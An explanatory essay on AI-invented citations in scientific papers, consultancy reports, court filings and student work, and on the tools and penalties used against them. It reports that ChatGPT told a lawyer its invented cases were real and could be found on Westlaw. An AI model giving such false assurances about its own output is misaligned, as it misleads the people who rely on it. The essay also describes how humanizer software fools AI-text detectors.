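In September 2025 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a commentary by two Israeli researchers on clusters of immune cells in the membranes around the ageing brain, and it retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose Fault Is It?") that the researchers told the journal they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn the PubMed identifiers of the papers they wanted to cite into formatted references, and had not checked the result. The commentary had more than a dozen references, most of which do not appear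 in any public database.

If this account is right, the authors never asked for suggestions and had probably chosen real papers. PubMed itself offers a simple lookup that turns an identifier into a reference. A language model that skips the lookup can only generate a reference that fits the rest of the text, such as one with a believable title about the ageing brain.

The authors could have caught this by comparing each title with the paper they meant to cite. They may not have thought to check because people expect formatting software to rearrange details, not invent them. Advice to verify whatever a chatbot "finds" would not have covered this case, so the rule needs to cover any reference that has passed through a language model, even if it was correct beforehand.

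The authors had also used AI to generate the commentary's first figure, which the journal's rules forbid, so the retraction does not show how PNAS would treat invented references alone.

In a milder case, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a paper in a dental journal had cited his work. The reference had a title similar to that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped to identify references, "which were all independently reviewed and verified", and that this corrupted one had been included by mistake during drafting. The journal corrected the reference in March 2026, after Cabanac reported it.

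### Reports without peer review

Governments and consultancies also publish long reports with reference lists, usually without outside reviewers. Deloitte wrote one for the Australian government about a system that automatically penalised welfare recipients. According to GPTZero, which sells a reference checker, the government department published the report in July 2025 but identified more than 50 suspect citations only after an outsider had contacted the *Australian Financial Review*. Some of the report's quotations and court cases were also invented. Deloitte refunded A$98,000 of its A$440,000 fee.

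The US government also changed the citations in its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health between 28 and 30 May 2025, while newspapers were reporting that some of the sources did not exist. GPTZero says its software had flagged most of the invented sources that the newspapers mentioned. In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* that KPMG, another large consultancy, had also cited invented sources in a report on AI.

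Journalists or other outsiders uncovered these cases. Yin and colleagues expect invented references to be more common in government and company reports than in science, because nobody indexes such reports systematically and fewer people check them. This is plausible, but no one seems to have measured it. Famous reports get more scrutiny than ordinary ones, so we can't estimate the rate from a handful of scandals.

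### Checkers and false alarms

Software can look up thousands of references quickly, and publishers have begun to use it. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns with Grounded AI's tool. *Science*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* told reporters they have ways to check references. Researchers have built free tools, including CheckIfExist and bibCheck. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* mentions another, CiteAudit, whose developers found that commercial language models were poor at catching invented references.

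Most checkers flag references they can't find, so they can wrongly flag a real work that has an abbreviated title or is in another language. Of the 100 most suspicious publications that Naddaf and Quill checked, 22 cited only real works, and the pair could not determine whether another 13 did.

Sakai and colleagues' software flagged at least one reference as suspect in 2,950 papers, but only 295 of those papers contained an invented reference. Papers with more flags were more likely to contain one. The share was 5% for papers with one flag, 14% for those with two and 61% for those with four, and all ten papers with nine or more flags contained an invented reference. Conference organisers who rejected every paper with exactly one flag would have turned away 2,133 papers wrongly to catch 123. Acting only on papers with several flags would avoid most of these wrongful rejections, but it would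 miss about two-thirds of the affected papers, which had just one or two flags.

Someone therefore has to check the flagged references by hand. Bienz and colleagues' tool leaves about five to ten per paper, so the organisers of a conference with 350 papers would have to look up between 1,750 and 3,500 references. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI conference, worked with GPTZero to screen more than 700,000 citations for its 2026 meeting. The software flagged 9,000 of them, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for manual checking. The organisers rejected manuscripts confirmed to contain invented references but did not say how many.

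Warnings would take less work to check if they went to authors before submission, because an author can usually resolve a false alarm in a minute by opening the paper, while a reviewer must search for it. Sakai and colleagues recommend giving authors tools that produce these warnings. Authors who received a list of their unmatched references would also find it hard to say later that they had not known about them.

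Better checking tools will not solve every problem with AI-generated citations. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, said that existing tools cannot reliably identify highly realistic invented references. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, considers invented references the "low-hanging fruit" and worries more about AI-generated citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete.

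### Mistake or misconduct?

Publishers agree that authors are responsible for their references, but they respond differently to invented ones. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions containing invented references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions, and Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor problems. Kleinert says *The Lancet* will reject a paper over inappropriate invented references, even if the acceptance process has begun, and may contact the authors' institution if the problem is widespread.

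Individual editors can be stricter than their publisher. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy* for Taylor & Francis, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She does not let the authors resubmit. The Decoder reports that arXiv threatens a one-year ban for authors who leave unchecked AI output, including invented references, in a manuscript.

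In a commentary on the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue that a journal should retract any paper with an invented reference. Authors take responsibility for the whole paper, and the threat of retraction might make them check more carefully.

David Resnik, an ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how the paper uses the reference. He and Hosseini argue that citing nonexistent works is misconduct when the works serve as data. If a review combines ten trials and two of them do not exist, part of its evidence is made up. But an invented reference for the statement that a disease is common has no effect on an experiment described in the same paper. Topaz likewise favours retraction when invented references are central to the conclusions, and correction for only one or two incidental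 ones. He told Retraction Watch that many of these are probably honest mistakes.

Some commenters on that article rejected the word "honest", arguing that an invented reference proves the authors cited something they had not read. This is usually true, though the PNAS authors may have read the right papers and printed the wrong references. Sakai and colleagues add that authors can copy an invented reference from Google Scholar without using a chatbot. They found one such entry, for a supposed 2024 conference paper, cited in more than one paper. They oppose penalties for authors whose papers the conferences have already accepted, and would encourage voluntary corrections instead.

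Whether this counts as research misconduct also depends on intent, according to Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS. She says that institutions, not journals, decide whether a case meets the definition. An author who pastes in an unchecked reference may not mean to deceive anyone but knows that nobody has checked it, and institutions will have to decide how much that knowledge matters. Sweden's national misconduct committee recently dismissed a complaint against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, over alleged hallucinated references in a book. Dignum denied that any were fabricated and spoke of "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

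Resnik's approach is more proportionate to the harm than automatic retraction, which would remove sound experiments from the literature because of a careless sentence in the introduction. But it requires an editor to read each paper and judge what the reference was for, which is slow when thousands of papers are affected. Automatic retraction would also need some human checking, since about one in eleven of the references that Topaz and colleagues flagged was probably not invented.

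Authors are sometimes penalized severely. After a journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong in December 2025, the paper's corresponding author, a professor, gave up the post of associate dean, even though the first author was a doctoral student. But publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit, so an author who doesn't check references currently runs little risk. Raising the chance of discovery, for example by screening every submission, would probably change more authors' habits than harsher penalties for the few who are caught.

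## Do lawyers and judges check what a chatbot cites?

Lawyers have stronger reasons than scientists to check their citations, because opponents look for mistakes in every filing and judges can impose fines. Many still don't check. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database *AI Hallucination Cases*, had identified 2,334 court decisions about hallucinated material by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A quick search exposes most invented cases, but finding a false account of a real case takes much longer.

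### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that deadline.

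Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine", according to Judge Castel's 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*. He first asked it to argue the point, then to provide cases, then to show him more. ChatGPT generated excerpts from at least six decisions that do not exist. Schwartz searched for the full text of one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it.

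Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it.

Castel searched for the cases too, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca got more time by saying he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. LoDuca then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with ChatGPT's texts of the cases attached. *Varghese* begins with a claim over the death of a man called George and continues with a claim by a man called Anish, who could not board an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

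Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It said they were all real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May he gave the court screenshots of these answers, as if ChatGPT had reassured him before he relied on the cases. In June he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth. Either way, ChatGPT had supplied the cases itself, so its answers did not verify them. The lawyers first admitted on 25 May that the cases were invented, and they never withdrew the brief.

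Castel punished the lawyers for acting in bad faith, not for using ChatGPT. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, without a request from Avianca, precedent required him to find bad faith, and "poor and sloppy research" would not have been enough. LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the brief without reading a single case, swearing to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and lying about the vacation. Schwartz did so by keeping quiet about his failed search for *Varghese* and giving conflicting accounts of his questions to ChatGPT. He also claimed to have used ChatGPT only to "supplement" his research, although he had found nothing anywhere else.

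Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders. He ordered them and their firm to pay a total of $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

### A duty that comes with the signature

Castel applied an existing rule, under which a lawyer who signs a document has a duty of reasonable inquiry. That duty continues after filing, so lawyers who keep defending an argument after learning it is baseless break the rule again.

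The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, requires managers of law firms to set clear policies, according to the legal data company Vaquill. The amount of verification it requires depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible, since a list of possible arguments needs less checking than a quotation in a brief, but it leaves each firm to decide how much checking is enough.

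The English High Court took a similar position in 2025 in *Ayinde*, a case about lawyers who had submitted fictitious authorities. *Responsible Legal Augmentation*, an article on the judgment, reads it as rejecting both a ban on AI and uncritical use of it. Lawyers may use AI if they independently verify what it generates.

Some courts have considered making lawyers certify separately that they have checked their citations. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes Texas, considered but declined to adopt such a rule, Vaquill reports. Other courts impose the requirement only on lawyers already caught failing to check. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ordered one firm to file certifications for two years. A federal judge in Georgia ordered a lawyer to submit a sworn statement with every document, confirming that the lawyer had personally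 checked all its citations and quotations, Charlotin records. Lawyers already take on the duty to check when they sign a filing, so a separate certificate adds little. It may still remind a busy lawyer to check, and it would make it harder to claim later that someone else was supposed to.

Briefs often carry several signatures, and courts differ on how to treat lawyers who signed but did little of the work. In February 2026 the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who had signed one side's filings broke the rule. It penalised four in proportion to their roles and imposed no further sanction on the fifth. A judge in Delaware found three lawyers at fault but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility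 for its errors.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. By October 2026 it had 2,184 entries from dozens of countries. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, partly because US court records are easier to search.

Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and counted the US entries by party. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The rest involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of this growth may reflect better coverage, because Charlotin was not yet collecting cases in 2023 and 2024.

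The number of cases worldwide now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

The fall is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because many decisions reach the database late. On 17 May it held 1,455 decisions. If the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, then by Robert's figures it now holds about 1,630 from before that date, so Charlotin must have added about 175 later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. A decision can also come months after the filing, so a drop in the autumn may reflect what lawyers did in the spring.

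Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Some of these courts issued a warning but no sanction. Vaquill found a professional sanction, such as a referral to the bar, in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. A separate British count, which also includes both suspected and confirmed cases, reached 100 in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

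A larger problem is that an invented case enters the database only if somebody notices it and a court writes about it. Clio's *AI Hallucination in Legal Filings* compares an earlier count of about 955 US decisions with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and calculates one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher. The figure is also a poor measure of AI's reliability, since most of those 40 million cases may not have involved a brief written with AI.

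Nobody knows how many filings US lawyers have used AI for. If the number were 100,000, the 587 entries would mean that courts had found a problem in about one in 170. If it were ten million, the figure would be one in 17,000. Stanford researchers examined 127,518 complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). But the headline of Stanford HAI's own article, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, says that proving AI use "is another matter".

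Charlotin does not consider hallucinations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. That is a fair description of the documented cases, but he cannot tell from his database how many others went unnoticed.

### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers behind 114 US cases in the database, from June 2023 to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%.

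Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. Schwartz's firm also lacked a subscription that covered the federal cases he needed. But small firms dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the errors even if their lawyers were no more careless than others. Large firms may make the same errors but have more people to catch them before filing.

Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool, and 18 of these mentioned some version of ChatGPT. In Vaquill's larger count, 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers named a tool. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named products sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead only because more people use it. A firm that banned ChatGPT but trusted its legal research tool would still be at risk, given the error rates of such tools.

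Pfefferkorn found no US prosecutors in the database, but some have appeared since, including a California prosecutor whom Charlotin lists among the cases from January 2026. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". According to the *Guardian*, as quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the reference apparently came from an AI response generated during an internet search. A law office's policy on chatbots may not cover such searches.

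### Real decisions with invented quotations

According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often consists of false quotations or false statements of law. A case in Delaware shows why these are harder to correct, even for a large firm with rules in place.

In January 2026, lawyers at Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in a dispute over legal fees. Their opponents pointed out that it contained invented quotations and false descriptions of the law. The next day, the lawyer who signed the brief admitted that he had used generative AI to revise it and had not verified the citations. He blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version. The judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* found that the corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of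 the law (Will, 2026).

One sentence in the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real decision, for the principle that people who manage a company nearly always have a financial stake in it. *Perconti* contains no such principle and concerns the use of a company's money for personal benefit. Someone had to read the decision to catch the error. A search for the case would have found it, and because the corrected brief had dropped the quotation marks, failing to find the exact words would no longer have raised suspicion.

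The lawyer then complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. He insisted that the cited authorities "are real". Will replied that there was nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations, and that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to check them to a paralegal, let alone an AI program.

Brinsa reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help draft and shorten the brief. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, but he did not verify them himself or look at them again before filing. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review all AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. Will accepted these precautions as a reason to spare the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

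This gives firms a good reason to adopt policies, which can protect them from penalties. But this firm's policy did not protect the court or the other side from the brief. It might have if the firm had required the signing lawyer to open each cited decision, but that is the slow part of the work.

Other lawyers have filed corrections that did not fix the problem. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that contained more of them, Masnick (2026) reports. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that depended on them. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill. Deleting a citation is tempting because it takes seconds, while checking whether the argument has any real support means redoing the research.

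### When the judge has to catch it

Avianca's lawyers found the invented cases in *Mata*, and the opposing side found the false quotations in Delaware. But courts cannot count on opposing lawyers to catch such errors. In late 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reviewed a motion and found eight places where the cited authority did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or contained an inaccurate quotation. The court then waited for the other side's response, which flagged only one false quotation.

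Some judges miss invented cases. A Georgia judge sided with someone who relied on invented citations, in what appears to be the first known case of a judge doing so (Belanger, 2025, *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*). An appeals court threw out the order in 2025. The losing side had to appeal to get that result, and someone without the money to appeal could not have had the order overturned.

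Judges can also introduce false citations. Charlotin's database lists a judge as the party that relied on AI in one case from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, which involved four invented decisions. An invented case does more damage in a ruling than in a brief, because other lawyers may cite the ruling and have no reason to doubt its account of the law.

The volume of these cases makes careful checking harder. Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that by December 2025 Charlotin was learning of five or six a day. Each one takes time from other cases. In *Mata*, Castel had to ask the clerk of another court to confirm that *Varghese* did not exist.

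### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj of the University of Auckland argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that lawyers who check everything AI produces may save little time. He writes that any gain in efficiency "will be met by a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output (quoted in Law Journal Newsletters, 2026). According to Above the Law, he concludes that people grossly overestimate AI's value to legal practice because they underestimate the cost of verification.

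Suppose a lawyer needs six hours to research and write a brief that cites 12 cases. With a chatbot, the draft takes one hour. Checking that the cases exist takes two minutes each, or 24 minutes in all. Reading them closely enough to confirm what they say takes another 20 minutes each, or four hours. The total is almost five and a half hours, so the lawyer saves about half an hour. If two of the cases are useless and the lawyer has to replace them, the saving may disappear.

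A practising lawyer objects in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that Yuvaraj has no new empirical evidence, and that lawyers adopt AI for particular parts of a file. The second point is the best reply to Yuvaraj, because the balance between the benefit of AI and the work of checking it differs so much between tasks. A lawyer who asks for a timeline of a client's emails can quickly check it against documents they already know. If they ask for weaknesses in a draft, they can ignore the bad suggestions without looking anything up. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for legal research, where checking an answer means reading the cases.

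Lawyers should have been reading the cases before chatbots too, so not all of those four hours are extra work. AI adds the time spent on cases that turn out to be fake or irrelevant, and better models and research tools should reduce that time. But if most of the time AI promised to save came from not reading the cases, careful lawyers could never have saved it.

How hard it is to check a citation also depends on the kind of error. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free case law site CourtListener. Its lookup tool shows whether a citation leads to a real case, and its software can compare a whole brief with more than 18 million citations. Lawyers usually need a paid service to find out whether a later court has overturned a decision, and they have to read the decision to see whether it supports the argument.

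A complete check of the sources would still miss some errors. In research that Hicks cites from the legal AI company Harvey, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief could be accurate. A lawyer has to know the client's case well to notice what is missing, and one who has let AI do the research and drafting may know it less well.

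### Do heavier penalties work?

Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The amounts include fines and payments of the other side's legal fees. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette*. A few lawyers have also temporarily lost the right to practise. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before the court for six months.

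Other judges prefer leniency. In August 2026, Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge, declined to sanction a lawyer who understood how serious the error was, but warned that another mistake might bring sanctions. Konnath's *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* (2026) reports that an Indiana judge rejected a proposed $7,500 penalty, citing recent guidance from the Seventh Circuit. In another case, an appeals court only reminded a creditor's lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", though one judge dissented and called for sanctions. The UIC Law Library, in *Oozing Into the Courts*, doubts that such a reminder will deter anyone.

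The growth in cases after *Mata* doesn't prove that penalties fail, because lawyers were also using AI more. In a 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. As use grows, the number of false citations can rise even if each lawyer becomes more careful. The recent fall doesn't prove that penalties work either, because models improved while some penalties were getting heavier.

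Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants is a rough test of whether penalties deter lawyers. Both groups benefit from better models, but only lawyers can lose a licence, and the litigants in Charlotin's entries from January 2026 mostly received warnings or no penalty. If penalties strongly deterred lawyers, their share of US cases should have fallen. It was about 42% in October 2025 in Pfefferkorn's data, about 40% in June 2026 according to UNC Law Library, and 39% in October. This is a small decline at most and no sign of a strong deterrent effect, although the shares include older cases and the two groups may have taken up AI at different rates.

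Some lawyers repeat the offence. Five of those in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and one appeared in four within 30 days. A penalty would hardly have had time to change that lawyer's habits, but *Mata* had been well known for two years by then. Pfefferkorn expects that some lawyers would file briefs with false citations even if every court made them first attest that AI is unreliable.

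The effect may be weak partly because courts often base the penalty on what lawyers do after someone notices the error. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and told her that the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point in *Lnu*. A Colorado lawyer found fake cases in his own motion before a hearing, said nothing and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

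This is a good way to encourage confessions, which save courts time. It does less to make lawyers check before they file. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a one in twenty chance that anyone will notice an invented case. A $3,000 fine then costs $150 on average, which is less than many lawyers charge for an hour of work, though the lawyer also risks embarrassment and lost clients. Doubling the fine would raise the average to only $300.

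Courts could do more by making invented cases nearly certain to be caught. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with search tools caught every nonexistent case planted in old briefs. A court that ran such a check on every filing, and had a person confirm the results, could catch most invented cases before a judge relied on them. The court would still need someone to read decisions like *Perconti*.

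## Students: plagiarism, detection and learning

A student's essay usually has one reader, who may have a hundred others to mark, whereas a legal brief has an opponent who looks for mistakes in it. Teachers worry that students will pass off generated text as their own, hand in false statements or invented references, or fail to learn what the assignment was meant to teach. Each of these problems can occur without the others, though people often treat them as one. A student who asks a chatbot why the seasons change, believes a wrong explanation and repeats it in their own words has handed in false content without passing off any generated text. Another student might submit an accurate essay, openly say that it was generated, and learn nothing from it.

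Markers seldom recognise AI-generated work. Software that detects unaltered AI text well may miss it once another program has disguised it. The effect on learning seems to depend mostly on whether students ask a chatbot for explanations or for answers.

### What students do

Almost all British students now use AI for assessed work. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report a poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates from December 2025. Of these, 94% had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, up from 89% in the previous survey and just over half in the one before. The table shows some of the things they had done and what they considered acceptable, in percent:

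| Use in assessed work | Had done it | Considered it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Asking AI to explain concepts | 61 | 58 |
| Having AI summarise an article | 49 | 50 |
| Generating text and editing it before use | 25 | 23 |
| Including generated text directly | 12 | 15 |

Two years earlier, only 3% had included generated text directly. The true figures may be higher, because some students will not admit to something their university forbids.

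### Plagiarism without a copied author

Plagiarism usually means presenting another person's words or ideas as one's own. The rule against it protects the author, who deserves credit, and the teacher, who wants to mark the student's own work. Generated text seldom has an author to credit or an original to compare it with. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compared undergraduates who were allowed to use AI for an essay with a group without AI. A detector classified 22 percentage points more of the AI group's text as generated. A plagiarism checker, which looks for matching sentences on the web, flagged almost nothing in either group.

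Generated text is more like an essay bought from a ghostwriter. The ghostwriter agreed to the arrangement and has no complaint, but the teacher still can't learn anything about the student from the mark.

Schools and universities at first tried to keep chatbots out. Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT within a month of its release, and New York City announced a ban in January 2023. New York lifted its ban in May, and the head of its schools attributed the ban to "knee-jerk fear". In February 2023 the University of Hong Kong told its teachers that it would treat any use of AI in classes or assessments as plagiarism unless the instructor had agreed in writing. Under such a rule, a paragraph can be plagiarism even if nobody identifies a copied author, and the same paragraph can be acceptable in a course where the instructor has permitted AI.

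British universities have since become more willing to let students use AI, though unevenly. In Stephenson and Armstrong's poll, 37% of students agreed that their institution encouraged them to use AI and 36% disagreed. At the research-intensive Russell Group universities, the share who agreed rose from 26% to 39% in a year. Students remain unsure what they are allowed to do, and some told the pollsters they feared false accusations.

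### Work that markers did not notice

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tested whether markers would notice AI-generated work if nobody had warned them. They submitted answers written entirely by AI in five undergraduate psychology modules at a British university, across all years of the degree. Markers failed to detect 94% of the submissions. On average, the AI answers scored half a grade boundary higher than those of real students.

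This study is better evidence than a laboratory test in which people know that some of the texts are fake, because the markers were doing their ordinary work. It covers only one subject at one university, and markers may have become more suspicious since. But the models also write better now, and most students edit what they hand in, which makes AI-written text harder to recognise.

### How detectors work

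Universities have therefore turned to software. Many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and computes the probability it would have given to each token that actually comes next. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the text's perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because models write by choosing likely tokens. But people also write predictable sentences, especially in a language they are still learning.

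*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) distinguishes detectors that use simple statistics of this kind from "zero-shot" detectors, which make more elaborate comparisons, such as how two models rate the same text. Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and generated writing. A classifier can learn any difference between the two collections, including differences of style that have nothing to do with whether a human wrote the text.

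In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

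The two groups differed in age and in what they had written about, so language might not have caused the difference in flag rates. To test this, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT replace the words in the TOEFL essays with ones a native speaker might choose. The flag rate fell to 12%, so students could use ChatGPT in this way to avoid being falsely accused of using it. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their flag rate rose to 57%.

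Liang and colleagues tested a small number of essays on detectors from early 2023, most of which relied on the old model GPT-2. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that its product treated native and non-native writers differently only on texts under 300 words. Park and colleagues tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. A detector that flags everything probably has a badly set threshold, so these results are weak evidence about the products universities pay for, but they do show that no single error rate applies to all AI detectors.

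### Current detectors

The leading commercial detectors now wrongly flag human writing far less often. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of scholarly papers from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. When a language model wrote new abstracts from the full articles, Pangram detected 97% of them and GPTZero about 85%.

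A detector that makes no errors in 306 texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 1%. Suppose a university collects 1,000 essays, of which 100 are generated, and its detector catches 85 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the other 900. It will flag 94 essays, including nine by innocent students. Even at an error rate of 0.5%, a student who honestly writes 40 essays has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

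The risk of a false accusation also depends on which results a university treats as evidence of AI use. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both rarely labeled human writing "AI", but false positives became much more common when "mixed" labels also counted. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" labels and accepting less confident results raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

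Work that a student wrote and a chatbot polished is a harder problem. When Karr and colleagues had a model improve the wording of existing abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. They say this punishes acceptable editing, which is a little too strong, because their prompt asked for more than grammar corrections. It asked for a rewrite that sounded more human. If a university bans all generated wording, these flags are correct. But because detectors flag polished text as well as generated drafts, they cannot enforce a rule that allows students to polish their language but not to generate a draft.

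Dishonest students can use a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to fool detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran the generated texts through one called Undetectable AI, the two detectors flagged at most 4% of them. But Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 evaluation in which Pangram made almost no errors even on humanized text. The results may differ because the researchers used different humanizers and versions of Pangram. Both kinds of software change often, so a university that buys a detector cannot know how well it will work against the humanizers available next term.

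### Accusations

Some teachers ask the chatbot itself instead of using a detector. In 2023 a professor in the Texas A&M University system pasted students' assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. The answer was yes, and the professor gave the whole class failing marks. But ChatGPT cannot reliably recognise its own writing. The lawyer Steven Schwartz made much the same mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real.

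Purpose-built detectors have also flagged innocent students. In a test by *The Washington Post*, Turnitin's detector flagged the conclusion of an essay that a student had written herself. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* explains that such students find it hard to defend themselves because a detector gives only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can point to a matching source that anyone can compare with the student's work.

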